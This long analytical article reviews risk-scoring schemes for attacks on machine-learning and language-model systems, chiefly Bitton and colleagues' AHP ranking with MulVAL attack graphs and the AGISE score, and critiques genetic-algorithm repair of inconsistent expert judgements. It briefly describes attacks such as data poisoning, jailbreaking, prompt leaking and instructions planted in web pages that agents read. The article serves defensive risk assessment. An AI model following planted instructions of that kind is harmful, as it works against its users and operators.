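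Some of the printed scores seem inconsistent with the attributes. Evasion with a substitute trained on similar data demands less of the attacker than evasion with one trained on the real data, and the text lists the less demanding version among the most severe attacks. Yet the table gives it 7.1 and the more demanding version 7.6. Adding denial of service to tampering raises the score for poisoning with a substitute from 6.3 to 6.8 but leaves the score for white-box poisoning at 5.6. Because of these inconsistencies, a gap of half a point in this ranking is not a reliable basis for a decision.

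### From severity to risk in a production system

To assess whether an attacker can reach a company's model, which a severity score does not measure, the authors extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that generates attack graphs. These graphs map the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. MulVAL starts from facts about a network, such as which programs a server runs and which connections a firewall allows, and applies rules about what those facts make possible. Under one of the new rules, an attacker can carry out decision-based evasion if he can query a vulnerable model and knows its task.

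The risk at any point in the graph is the impact multiplied by the likelihood that the attacker reaches that point. If several steps must all succeed, their likelihoods are multiplied. For a software flaw, the likelihood is 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on whether CVSS rates the access complexity as low, medium or high. For a weakness in the model, the likelihood depends on the attack's performance.

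The authors demonstrated the method on a simplified, deliberately vulnerable network of their own design, in which the company retrains its model every hour. The tool found two routes to evasion. On one, the attacker poses as a customer, queries the model over the internet and finds an input that fools it:

0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20

On the other, he takes over the web server, uses it to reach the database that holds the training data, and poisons that data before the next retraining:

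0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

The paper concludes that the company should close the direct route first because poisoning, although it has the larger impact, depends on more things going right for the attacker.

This calculation uses neither the severity scores of the two attacks nor the panel's weights. Its impact values of 0.33 and 0.66 count each of the three possible harms as a third. Using the panel's weights for the harms changes the risks to 0.23 and 0.08 but leaves their order unchanged. The likelihoods matter more. The paper's equation assigns 0.71 to an attack with low performance and 0.35 to one with high performance, while the demonstration uses 0.35 for low. The equation is probably wrong, because a weak attack should succeed less often. But with 0.71, the risk from the poisoning route would also be 0.20, and the company would have no reason to prefer one repair to the other.

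### What the ranking supports

Bitton and colleagues checked the panel's judgements for consistency and for agreement among its members, but did not compare the ranking with incidents, attacks on real systems or a second panel's opinions. The ranking is best read as a documented summary of what eight specialists thought in 2021, which is still useful to a security team with no such specialist. A company could test how hard it is to obtain training data or a model file by hiring testers to try and recording how long they take. How much a leak matters compared with a wrong decision depends on the company.

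The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real-world, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2023), appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* and also combines AHP scores with attack graphs. Later work has taken up the general approach. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL again, adding rules for applications built on AI agents. *FRAME* (2025), also from Ben-Gurion University, is a framework that lets system owners without expertise in adversarial attacks assess their own risks from them. Its developers tried it on six real applications and report strong agreement with experts' analysis. This is a better test than any in the 2021 paper, though the benchmark is still expert opinion.

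### Language models and agents in 2026

Some of the 2021 ranking still applies to language models. Attacks that need only queries remain easy to attempt, because anyone with an account can query a commercial chatbot. Other judgements no longer apply to every model. The panel considered the model file the hardest thing to get, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs for download. An attacker who downloads one has full knowledge of the model, and by the formula above, white-box evasion would rise from 6.9 to 8.4, ahead of every attack in the table. The paper's attack graphs can represent a public model, but its severity table gives each attack a single fixed score.

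The hierarchy has no category for some other attacks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a list, compiled by the security organisation OWASP, of risks to AI agents that includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. An attacker can do some of this by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read, without querying the model or touching its training data. The three kinds of impact are also too coarse for agents, because tampering with a chatbot that only answers questions and tampering with an agent that can spend money would both count as 0.066.

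Newer schemes add the missing attributes but do not necessarily weight them more carefully. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) assesses threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, using a scoring system called AIVSS. It takes the plain average of a CVSS score and a score for agent-specific risks, then multiplies by factors for the maturity of the threat and for existing defences. The equal weighting keeps the result between 0 and 10, but it is not based on a panel or data. Different weights can change the score considerably. In one configuration, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 has an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies an agent score of only about 4. If CVSS counted for three quarters instead of half, the AIVSS score would be about 7.5.

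The two halves can also differ in the other direction. *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of add-on skills for language-model agents, gives supply-chain flaws a mean CVSS score of only 2.3 out of 10, but a mean of 2 out of 3 on two of its five agent-specific dimensions. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) keeps the CVSS formulas and applies them to whole attack paths in a healthcare system. When no recorded software flaw matches a threat to a language model, the assessors pick a similar one, adapt its values and write down their reasons.

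## AGISE: a security score for general-purpose AI models

A company choosing between two language models needs to know how secure each one is overall, and a ranking of attacks does not show this. In *A Novel Artificial General Intelligence Security Evaluation Scheme*, Chen, Zhang and Jiang (2024) propose a single score for each model. Their scheme, AGISE, derives weights from experts' pairwise comparisons, uses a genetic algorithm to repair any comparison matrix that is too inconsistent, and turns a model's readings on 17 indicators into a score from 1 to 10. Chen, Zhang and Jiang work at the Third Research Institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, in Shanghai, and at Southeast University.

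Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The paper never defines the term, but its introduction treats progress in large language models as progress in AGI, and its indicators include jailbreaks and leaked prompts, so "AGI" here means the large-model systems of 2024. Other Chinese researchers distinguished large models from AGI. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), which introduces a journal's special issue on the security of large models, states that these models had not yet achieved AGI. AGISE has no indicator for the dangers people often associate with AGI, such as a system escaping human control.

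The parts of the scheme come from older work on network security, and none of AGISE's 27 references is about language models. Yuan and Ren had already used AHP at the same institute to assess information systems under China's graded protection rules (*Application of AHP to security protection ability comprehensive evaluation during classified evaluation*). AGISE's scoring step comes from a technique called grey clustering. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*Grey evaluation model and algorithm of network attack effectiveness*, 2009) and Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Evaluation of the Attack Effect Based on Improved Grey Clustering Model*, 2021) used grey methods to judge how much damage a network attack does. *Grey clustering evaluation based on AHP and interval grey number* combined grey clustering with AHP weights to assess an airline's flight safety.

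### Four risk types and seventeen indicators

The hierarchy divides the overall score into four types of risk, and each type into indicators. The table gives each indicator's weight within its type, its overall weight (the weight within the type multiplied by the weight of the type), and its readings for the two models tested.

| Type | Indicator | Weight in type | Overall weight | Model 1 | Model 2 |
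|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | DDoS attack | 0.048 | 1.9% | 8 | 9 |
| | Data poisoning | 0.227 | 9.0% | 8 | 7 |
| | Bot attack | 0.100 | 3.9% | 6 | 4 |
| | Jailbreaking | 0.468 | 18.5% | 5 | 8 |
| | Prompt leaking | 0.157 | 6.2% | 9 | 5 |
| Model reliability | Interpretability | 0.052 | 0.3% | 6 | 2 |
| | Usability | 0.310 | 1.5% | 6 | 7 |
| | Model property protection | 0.045 | 0.2% | 8 | 5 |
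| | Robustness | 0.196 | 1.0% | 8 | 8 |
| | Failure resolution rate | 0.124 | 0.6% | 9 | 7 |
| | Access control | 0.274 | 1.3% | 7 | 6 |
| Service security | Content response management | 0.500 | 7.4% | 8 | 8 |
| | Content abuse management | 0.500 | 7.4% | 9 | 7 |
| Data security and privacy protection | Storage security | 0.483 | 19.7% | 7 | 9 |
| | Quality review | 0.059 | 2.4% | 5 | 8 |
| | Privacy collection compliance | 0.144 | 5.9% | 5 | 7 |
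| | Privacy protection | 0.314 | 12.8% | 7 | 9 |

A DDoS attack floods a service with traffic until it fails. Prompt leaking means getting a model to reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it. The paper names the indicators but describes no test for any of them, so two laboratories could measure "robustness" in different ways and both claim to have followed AGISE.

The grouping is also debatable. AGISE places jailbreaks and data poisoning under network security, although both exploit how a model learns and responds, and neither requires a flaw in the network. It places robustness under model reliability, but robustness normally includes resistance to hostile inputs, so it overlaps with jailbreaks and data poisoning. This conflicts with AHP's requirement that indicators be independent.

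### Rebuilding the type weights

The authors print every comparison matrix, so anyone can recalculate the weights. This is the matrix for the four risk types, with its row geometric means:

| | Network | Reliability | Service | Data | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2.141 | 0.395 |
| Model reliability | 1/7 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0.263 | 0.048 |
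| Service security | 1/3 | 5 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.803 | 0.148 |
| Data security and privacy | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2.213 | 0.408 |

The weights match the published ones to four decimal places. The largest eigenvalue is about 4.137, which gives a consistency index of 0.0456. Dividing that by the paper's random index for four items, 0.89, gives the published consistency ratio of 0.0512. This is below both Saaty's limit of 0.10 and the stricter limit of 0.09 that Decision Lens recommends for four items.

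The weights still reverse one of the experts' judgements. The matrix puts network security further above reliability (7) than data security (6), but the corresponding weight ratios are 8.1 and 8.4. This is an example of the fault that Bana e Costa and Vansnick described, but it has almost no effect on the score.

The weight of about 5% for model reliability matters much more. It follows directly from the experts' ratings. They rated the other three types 7, 5 and 6 times as important as reliability, and those three answers alone would give reliability 1/19 of the total, or 5.3%. The authors say they built the matrix from the frequency and influence of each risk, but they publish no frequencies and do not explain why reliability was rated so low.

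A model's reliability hardly affects its overall score, which would change by less than half a point if the reliability score moved from one end of its scale to the other. Prompt leaking alone counts for more than all six reliability indicators together. This weighting could suit an authority that is mainly worried about attacks and stolen data, but it would suit a hospital badly, because a secure model that often gives wrong answers could still hurt patients.

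Although reliability has a weight of only 5%, AGISE gives about 34% of the overall weight to jailbreaks, data poisoning and prompt leaking, all of which involve weaknesses in the model itself. With AHP, how risks are grouped can affect the weights as much as the experts' comparisons do. If all three attacks had been classed under reliability and the experts had still given that type 5%, the attacks would have counted for very little.

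### Grey clustering

AGISE first uses grey clustering rather than directly multiplying the readings by the weights. Grey clustering is part of grey system theory, a set of methods that J. L. Deng introduced in 1982 for problems with small samples and incomplete information. "Grey" means the information is only partly known.

Grey clustering gives each reading a degree of membership, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), in classes such as low, medium and high. A reading of 6 out of 10 might be partly medium and partly high, whereas a sharp cutoff would put it in only one class. For each risk type, the assessor adds up its indicators' memberships in each class, multiplying each by the indicator's weight, and converts the totals into one score. A type whose readings are mostly high gets a score near 10.

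AGISE's version has s classes, with class 1 for the highest readings and class s for the lowest. A membership function, which the paper calls a whitening weight function, converts a reading x into a degree of membership. If a is the boundary value of the class and aₛ is the top of the scale, the function is:

f(x) = exp[(x − a)/x] when x is below a

f(x) = exp[(x − a)/(x − aₛ)] when x is above a

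Membership is therefore 1 at the boundary and falls towards 0 on either side, except in the two end classes. Every reading above the boundary of class 1 belongs fully to class 1, and every reading below the boundary of the lowest class belongs fully to that class.

For each class p, the assessor multiplies each indicator's membership by the indicator's weight and adds up the results:

σₚ = w₁f₁ₚ(x₁) + w₂f₂ₚ(x₂) + … + wₙfₙₚ(xₙ)

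Dividing each σₚ by the sum over all classes gives shares δₚ that add up to one. The score for the risk type is then:

γ = (s − Σ p × δₚ) × 10/(s − 1)

If all the membership is in class 1, the score is 10. If it is all in the lowest class, the score is 0, slightly below the paper's stated range of 1 to 10.

Model 1's service security makes a short example, because it has only two indicators, with readings of 8 and 9 and equal weights. The paper gives neither the number of classes nor their boundaries, so let us assume three classes, a scale that ends at 10, and boundaries at 4 and 7. Both readings are above 7 and belong fully to the high class. Their memberships in the medium class are e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007. They have the same memberships in the low class, because AGISE's formulas give the two lowest classes the same boundary. The weighted sums are 1, 0.071 and 0.071, and the shares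 are 0.876, 0.062 and 0.062. This gives:

γ = (3 − 1.187) × 10/2 = 9.07

The published score is 9.138, so the invented boundaries give a result close to it. For model 2, which has readings of 8 and 7, they give 7.49, but the published score is 8.752. Moving the lower boundary from 4 to 3 raises the result to 8.07 with the same readings and weights. The boundaries therefore influence the score much as weights do, and someone has to choose them. Wang, Fang and colleagues make this choice explicit in their version of grey clustering, in which decision-makers adjust the functions to suit their preferences.

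### The two test models

The paper describes its data only as measurements from "two types of AGI models". The next table compares the published type scores with the weighted averages of the readings, which a plain weighted sum would have given.

| Type | Model 1: average reading | Model 1: score | Model 2: average reading | Model 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | 6.55 | 7.313 | 6.95 | 9.026 |
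| Model reliability | 7.13 | 8.944 | 6.57 | 5.346 |
| Service security | 8.50 | 9.138 | 7.50 | 8.752 |
| Data security and privacy | 6.59 | 4.761 | 8.65 | 9.470 |
| Published overall score | | 5 | | 8 |

Grey clustering can change the results considerably. Model 1's average readings for network security and data security are almost identical, at 6.55 and 6.59, but its scores are 7.313 and 4.761. The formulas allow class boundaries to differ between indicators, which could produce this gap. Different boundaries may be justified, since a reading of 7 could be alarming on one indicator and ordinary on another. Without knowing the boundaries, nobody outside the project can tell whether the gap is justified or a mistake.

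The last step should be easy to check, because the paper defines the overall score as the sum of the type scores multiplied by the type weights. For model 1 this gives:

0.3949 × 7.313 + 0.0485 × 8.944 + 0.1482 × 9.138 + 0.4084 × 4.761 = 6.62

For model 2 it gives:

0.3949 × 9.026 + 0.0485 × 5.346 + 0.1482 × 8.752 + 0.4084 × 9.470 = 8.99

The published scores are 5 and 8. Rounding down would explain the 8, from 8.99, but not the 5, because 6.62 would become 6. Calculating the weights from the eigenvector instead of the geometric means gives the same two results to within 0.01. Applying the weights directly to the readings, without grey clustering, gives 6.9 and 7.7, which does not explain the 5 either.

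For model 1's score to round to 5, data security would need at least 71% of the weight, even if all the rest went to network security, the model's next-lowest score. The published weight is 41%. Either the calculation includes a step that the paper doesn't describe, or at least one of the printed numbers is wrong. The 1.6-point gap for model 1 is large on a ten-point scale, and it happens to make the difference between the two models look bigger, at 3 points instead of 2.4.

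The ranking of the two models is more robust than their scores. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on tests of AI capability, recommends reporting every composite score with an equal-weight version and a range showing how the result varies with the weights. Its sample report gives a score of 58% with equal weights and 52–61% with other weights. AGISE reports neither, but its published type scores allow the check. With equal weights for the four types, model 1 scores 7.54 and model 2 scores 8.15. Model 2 stays ahead until reliability has about 43% of the weight, if the other three types keep the same weights relative to one another. The low weight the experts gave reliability therefore widens the gap between the models but does not change their order.

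### Does a high score mean danger or safety?

Model 2's higher score could mean that it is safer or more dangerous. The paper describes results from 1 to 10 as the threat level "from low to high", which would make model 2 the more dangerous one. It also refers to determining "the level of the attack behaviour", and its table of readings is titled "The dataset of attack". This wording would fit the earlier schemes that measured the effect of network attacks.

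It fits many of AGISE's own indicators poorly. A high reading for robustness, failure resolution rate or privacy protection would normally be a good sign, but a high reading for jailbreaking could mean that the model is either easy or hard to jailbreak. The paper does not say which, or whether any readings were reversed before being combined. If none were, the score could add strengths to weaknesses. For example, Model 2 has a 9 for storage security and an 8 for jailbreaking. It could be good at both storing data safely and resisting jailbreaks, bad at both, or good at one and bad at the other. In the last case, the total would have no clear meaning.

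This is the most serious gap for anyone using the scheme, because a buyer who guesses wrong would choose the worse model. One sentence per indicator explaining what 1 and 10 mean would close it.

### "Reliable, consistent and objective"

The authors claim that AGISE makes evaluation "reliable, consistent and objective". Consistency is the best supported of these claims. They criticise an earlier AHP scheme for network attacks because its developers did not test or correct their comparison matrices, and AGISE does both. Four of its five matrices met Saaty's limit without correction, and the genetic algorithm reduced the consistency ratio of the fifth, for model reliability, from 0.113 to 0.031. One of the four, for service security, could not have failed because it compares only two indicators. But these ratios describe only the experts' answers, not the readings, the class boundaries or the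 final sum, where the paper's numbers are inconsistent.

Objectivity is harder to defend. The weights come from "expert evaluation", and the paper does not report how many experts there were, what they specialise in, or how their answers were combined. Bitton and colleagues at least reported the size of their panel and how far its members agreed. An algorithm that adjusts an expert's answers follows fixed rules, but it starts from opinions, and somebody has to choose its goal. The readings have the same problem. All 34 are whole numbers, and the paper does not explain how a measurement such as a jailbreak success rate becomes a 5 or an 8. They may be rounded measurements or ratings that a person assigned.

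To show that the scheme is reliable, a second panel would have to fill in the matrices, or a second team would have to test the same models, and get results close to the first. The paper reports no such trial. Outsiders cannot run one either, because the paper does not name the two models and states that the data are not publicly available.

The experiments also don't compare the scores with anything outside the scheme. The paper concludes that the results "can reflect the AGI security situation correctly", but they show only that the formulas produce two different scores, and that these differ mainly because of the two types with the largest weights. Any weighted sum would behave this way. A real test would take models whose weaknesses are already known, for example from security testers' attempts to break them, and check whether AGISE ranks them correctly.

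Even so, the paper prints its matrices and readings, which is more than many scoring schemes disclose. Without them, readers couldn't see the discrepancy in the totals. Other researchers could rerun the whole calculation if they also had the class boundaries, a definition of each indicator and the direction of its scale.

AGISE seems to have attracted little independent use or criticism so far, but work on the same problem has continued. The Third Research Institute also worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ant Group on a white paper about assessing generative models, according to AntTech's *2024 Generative Large Model Security Assessment White Paper Released* (2024). Researchers from the same Southeast University school as AGISE's authors helped to write *A Safety and Security-Centered Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), which relies on the judgement of several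 models and still describes the lack of comprehensive evaluation methods as a substantial obstacle. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also finds existing frameworks for grading these risks inadequate. AHP remains in use, and *大模型网络安全风险识别与评价体系研究* (Cai, 2026) combines it with fuzzy evaluation in a scheme for multimodal models.

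## Repairing contradictory judgements with a genetic algorithm

When a comparison matrix fails the consistency check in AHP, the usual remedy is to ask the expert to reconsider. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) allows either the expert to repair the matrix or the assessors to exclude it. AGISE instead uses a genetic algorithm to repair it.

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. The computer scientist John Holland set out the method in 1975. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function. It then builds the next generation by combining parts of the better candidates and making a few random changes. After many generations, the population usually contains good solutions, but not necessarily the best possible one.

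### How the search works

The program needs each candidate matrix in a form that it can cut up and recombine. The entries above the diagonal are enough, because they determine the rest. AGISE's matrix for model reliability compares six indicators, so its string has 6 × 5/2 = 15 entries:

1/7, 2, 1/4, 1/3, 1/6, 5, 2, 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 2, 1, 1/3

With 17 possible values for each entry, there are 17¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁸, possible matrices. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about 90,000 years.

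Tajani, Tajani and colleagues (2023) describe each step of such a search in *A metaheuristic approach to improve consistency of the pairwise matrix in AHP*. Their program first fills a population of strings with random values from the scale. It then chooses parents by spinning a "roulette wheel" on which fitter candidates get larger slices.

Crossover then combines two parents. One of the paper's examples uses four items, so each string has six entries. The first parent is 2, 1/5, 7, 3, 1/9, 1/2 and the second is 1/2, 7, 8, 2, 4, 1/4. Cutting both after the third entry and swapping the ends gives one child with 2, 1/5, 7, 2, 4, 1/4 and a second child with the remaining pieces. Uniform crossover instead swaps or keeps the entry at each position independently.

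Mutation replaces a randomly chosen entry with a new value, for example 1/2 with 1/5, and can introduce values that neither parent had. The program also copies the best 10% of each generation unchanged into the next. In the experiments, parents exchanged entries with a probability of 0.9, and the mutation probability was 0.05.

Genetic algorithms are evidently good at finding consistent matrices. With six items and a population of 60, the best random matrix had a consistency ratio of 0.257, but by the tenth iteration, after about 600 candidates, the program had used uniform crossover to find one with a ratio of 0.082. With 15 items and a population of 200, it took 101 iterations to get below 0.1.

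But a consistent matrix is easy to find without any search. A matrix of all 1s, for example, has a consistency ratio of 0. Finding one that still represents the expert's opinion is harder. Tajani and colleagues start their search from random matrices and use the consistency ratio alone as their fitness function, so nothing keeps the result close to any expert's answers. They intend experts to choose from the set of acceptable matrices that the search produces, but an expert would have to read 15 numbers in each matrix to recognise the one that reflects her view.

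Costa (2011), in *A Genetic Algorithm to Obtain Consistency in Analytic Hierarchy Process*, starts from the expert's matrix instead. The program adds small random disturbances to its entries and lets these disturbances evolve. Costa first used 1 − CR as the fitness function. Because the program can change both halves of the matrix, a candidate might put item 1 at 3 times item 2 but item 2 at half of item 1. Costa therefore added a penalty, NR, for pairs of entries whose product strays too far from 1:

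fitness = 1 − (CR + NR)

Costa tested the program on published matrices from Saaty's work:

| Items | Population | CR before | CR after | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.117 | 0.074 | 1,380 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.532 | 0.091 | 291 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.238 | 0.0997 | 2,262 |
| 6 | 500 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 117 |

The results do not show how far each matrix moved from the original. The fitness function has no penalty for distance either, so how close a repaired matrix stays to the original depends on how large a disturbance the user permits. Reducing a consistency ratio from 0.532 to 0.091 must have changed at least one judgement substantially.

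The three-item case also suggests that the problem may not need a genetic algorithm. A population of 100 over 1,380 generations produces up to 138,000 candidates, but the 1 to 9 scale allows only 4,913 three-item matrices, so a program could check them all. With six items, only 240 matrices differ from the expert's in a single judgement, and 26,880 in exactly two. An ordinary computer can test all of these almost instantly and list every repair that works.

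### AGISE's fitness function

AGISE's fitness function is much harder to follow. In *A Novel Artificial General Intelligence Security Evaluation Scheme*, Chen, Zhang and Jiang build it from two functions, f and g. The first is the consistency ratio. The second contains the product of two terms, P₁ and P₂, and a variable x, which is presumably the value of f. P₁ equals 10 unless ω₁ is below 1.01, in which case it takes another value. P₂ is a sum over the items, and each term combines the neighbouring values ωᵢ and ωᵢ₊₁ with λ and an expression in φ.

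This specification is incomplete. The authors define neither φ nor x and do not explain what P₁ and P₂ are meant to reward. Elsewhere in the paper, ω stands for the weights. If it does here too, and the weights sum to one, ω₁ is always below 1.01 and the other case in P₁ never occurs. The sum in P₂ also runs to item n, where it requires a value ωₙ₊₁ that does not exist.

The authors say the program takes the entries above the diagonal as its string and applies selection, crossover and mutation. They do not give the population size, the crossover and mutation rates, the number of generations or the stopping rule. They also do not say whether new entries must come from the 1 to 9 scale. Another team would have to choose all of these settings and might well get a different matrix.

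None of the defined terms measures how far a candidate is from the expert's answers. Going by the published description, a candidate that overturned half of her judgements could score as well as one that changed a single number.

### One answer out of fifteen

The authors report only one use of the algorithm, on the comparisons for model reliability:

| | Interpretability | Usability | Property protection | Robustness | Failure resolution | Access control |
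|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1 | 1/7 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Usability | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Property protection | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Robustness | 4 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Failure resolution | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Access control | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Three of the judgements form a cycle. Usability is rated 2 times as important as robustness, robustness 2 times as important as failure resolution, and failure resolution 3 times as important as usability. The first two judgements imply that usability is 4 times as important as failure resolution, but the third implies that it is only 1/3 as important.

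The other indirect comparisons also favour usability, giving 7 × 1/3 = 2.33 through interpretability, 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 through property protection and 1 × 3 = 3 through access control. Perhaps somebody entered 1/3 where the expert meant 3, or perhaps the expert did think failure resolution more important and misjudged some of the other pairs. The matrix does not show which of these happened.

The correction lowered the published consistency ratio from 0.11329 to 0.03131, but the authors print only the resulting weights, not the repaired matrix. The next table shows the published weights beside our calculations for three possible repairs, each of which changes only one judgement. All the weights are row geometric means, and the ratios use AGISE's random index of 1.25 for six items.

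| Indicator | As entered | Usability over failure resolution: 1/2 | Robustness over failure resolution: 1 | Usability over failure resolution: 3 | Published after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Usability | 0.228 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.315 | 0.310 |
| Property protection | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Robustness | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.182 | 0.195 | 0.196 |
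| Failure resolution | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.204 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Access control | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.273 | 0.274 |
| Consistency ratio | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Reversing the suspect answer, from 1/3 to 3, reduces the consistency ratio to about 0.032. Usability replaces access control as the most important indicator, and failure resolution loses about a third of its weight. The published weights are very close to the weights this change produces.

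But the matrix could have passed with a smaller change. Moving the same answer by one step, from 1/3 to 1/2, gives a consistency ratio of 0.080, preserves the expert's order for that pair and keeps access control ranked first. Rating robustness and failure resolution as equally important also satisfies Saaty's rule, at 0.097, but *raises* the weight of failure resolution. The limit of 0.10 therefore does not determine which answer to change, in which direction or by how much.

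In AGISE the choice has little effect on the overall score, because model reliability counts for only about 5% of it. With the published weights, model 1's average reliability reading falls from 7.33 to 7.13, which would lower a plain weighted sum by 0.01. If reliability counted for 50%, the same change would lower the sum by about 0.1.

### A formula that reproduces the published weights

The published weights also suggest how the authors changed the matrix. The weights of interpretability, property protection, robustness and access control have the same proportions to one another as before the repair, and only usability and failure resolution have changed relative to the rest. A search that altered several entries at random would be unlikely to preserve the proportions among the other four.

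The plain average of the four indirect comparisons of usability with failure resolution is (2.333 + 1.25 + 4 + 3)/4, or 2.6458. If we replace 1/3 with this number and change nothing else, the row geometric means reproduce all six published weights to five decimal places. The consistency ratio is then 0.0313, which also matches the published value.

This average is what a known method of repair would produce. Ergu, Kou and colleagues look for contradictory answers by calculating an "induced bias matrix" from a comparison matrix A with n items:

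C = AA − nA

Each entry of AA is the sum of the comparisons of item i with item j through every item k. Two of these, where k is i or j, repeat the direct answer aᵢⱼ. Subtracting n times the direct answer gives the entry of C, which is the sum of the n − 2 indirect comparisons minus n − 2 times the direct one. If the matrix is consistent, every entry of C is 0. If a single answer is wrong, solving for the value that makes its entry in C equal 0 gives the average of the indirect comparisons.

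The method first finds the largest entry of C. In AGISE's matrix this is 15, for failure resolution against interpretability. The direct answer for that pair is 3, and the comparisons through the other four indicators give 21, 2, 2 and 2. The 21 is the product of two answers, failure resolution over usability (3) and usability over interpretability (7), so one of them is probably wrong. The original procedure still needs some judgement from the decision-maker at this stage. Ergu and colleagues note that its last two steps are hard to express as fixed rules.

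Chen, Zhang and Jiang cite Kou, Ergu and Shang's *Enhancing data consistency in decision matrix* (2014) as the source of their definition of a fitness function. That paper's abstract describes a bias-matrix method that preserves most of the original information by finding and changing only the most inconsistent entries, and it does not mention genetic algorithms. AGISE's list of symbols includes indices for the "maximum offset item", but none of its formulas use them.

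The authors probably found the worst answer and replaced it with the average of the indirect ones. This is an inference, because different matrices can have the same row geometric means, and a genetic algorithm could in principle have produced the same number. But a search for the lowest consistency ratio would have given about 2.4 for this entry, not 2.6458. If the inference is right, the published weights come from a simple formula that anyone can check, and the genetic algorithm in the paper's title contributed little or nothing to them.

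Either way, 2.6458 is not on Saaty's scale, so the expert could not have entered it. She said that failure resolution was more important than usability, but the weights are based on the opposite judgement.

### Putting a price on changing the expert's answers

A better fitness function would count distance from the original matrix as a cost. Suppose a program may change only AGISE's suspect answer and minimises

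cost = CR + α × |ln(new answer/old answer)|

where α sets how much a change costs. The logarithm treats a change from 1 to 2 and one from 1 to 1/2 as equally large. For the values between 1/3 and 3, the results are:

| Usability over failure resolution | CR | Distance | Cost if α = 0.01 | Cost if α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (as entered) | 0.113 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 1/2 | 0.080 | 0.41 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
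| 1 | 0.046 | 1.10 | 0.057 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 1.79 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 2.20 | 0.054 | 0.098 |

With α = 0.01, the program selects 2, which changes the expert's order by putting usability first. With α = 0.03, it selects 1, and access control stays first. With α = 0.1, the penalty for any change exceeds the gain, so the program leaves the matrix unchanged even though the matrix fails Saaty's rule. Whoever sets α therefore decides which indicator matters most, and the mathematics of AHP does not determine a correct value.

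*A modified procedure for synthesising ratio judgements in the analytic hierarchy process*, from 1999, uses a genetic algorithm to reconcile the preferences of a group's members, with the aim of changing them as little as possible. In *Improving AHP for construction with an adaptive AHP approach (A3)*, Lin, Wang and Yu automated the repair of inconsistent judgements for construction managers. They blamed some of the inconsistency on Saaty's scale, which they thought made it hard for people to state their preferences accurately.

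*Using genetic algorithm to improve consistency and retain authenticity* (Bose, 2020) treats consistency and faithfulness to the original answers as two separate objectives. Such a search produces a Pareto frontier, a set of matrices in which none can be made more consistent without moving further from the expert's answers. In the table above, the answers 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 2 form such a frontier. The answer 3 is not on it because 2 is closer to the original and at least as consistent. A frontier removes the need to fix α in advance, but somebody still has to pick a point on it. *3MO-AHP* (2022) extends the idea to more quality measures, which gives the user more to weigh up.

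Other methods repair judgements without genetic algorithms. *AHP Inconsistency Reduction Through Two Greedy Algorithms Application* offers two programs. The "conservative" one keeps most of the expert's information and stops once the consistency ratio is just below the limit, while the "progressive" one gives up more of that information to bring the ratio to zero or close to it. The paper reports that its approach outperformed the methods it was compared with and describes its solutions as fast and near optimal. *A gradient method for inconsistency reduction of pairwise comparisons matrices* (2021) changes the entries in small steps in the direction that lowers the inconsistency. *A Review Based on Various Applications* lists repairs by particle swarms and ant colonies, two more search methods inspired by animals.

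AI risk schemes rarely compare more than about ten items in one matrix, so the choice of search method should matter less than the choice of goal. Two programs that find the best solution to the same problem will return equally good matrices, but a program that minimises the consistency ratio can return a very different matrix from one that minimises the number of changed answers.

Genetic algorithms can also produce the weights themselves. For *Genetic algorithms-based fuzzy analytical hierarchical process (GA-FAHP)*, Singh, Ray and colleagues (2023) asked 1,600 Indian farmers to rate factors in adopting more nutritious crops as less important, important or more important. They built a comparison matrix from the totals and used a genetic algorithm to search for the weights that fitted it best. No farmer made pairwise comparisons, so there were no contradictory ones to repair. Other genetic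 algorithms infer weights from rankings of the options.

### Asking the expert again

Automatic repair avoids having to go back to the experts, who are busy and may have finished their work months before anyone notices a contradiction. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, individual follow-up is expensive. A program can also detect a likely slip, such as 1/3 in place of 3, that a tired expert would miss on a second reading.

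Asking the expert to revise her judgements doesn't guarantee a more honest answer either, because she may just adjust the numbers until they pass the consistency check, as members of Bitton and colleagues' panel may have done. A published algorithm at least applies the same rule to everyone. If the 1 to 9 scale forced the contradiction, an automatic correction may even be closer to what the expert believes than the answers the scale allowed her to give.

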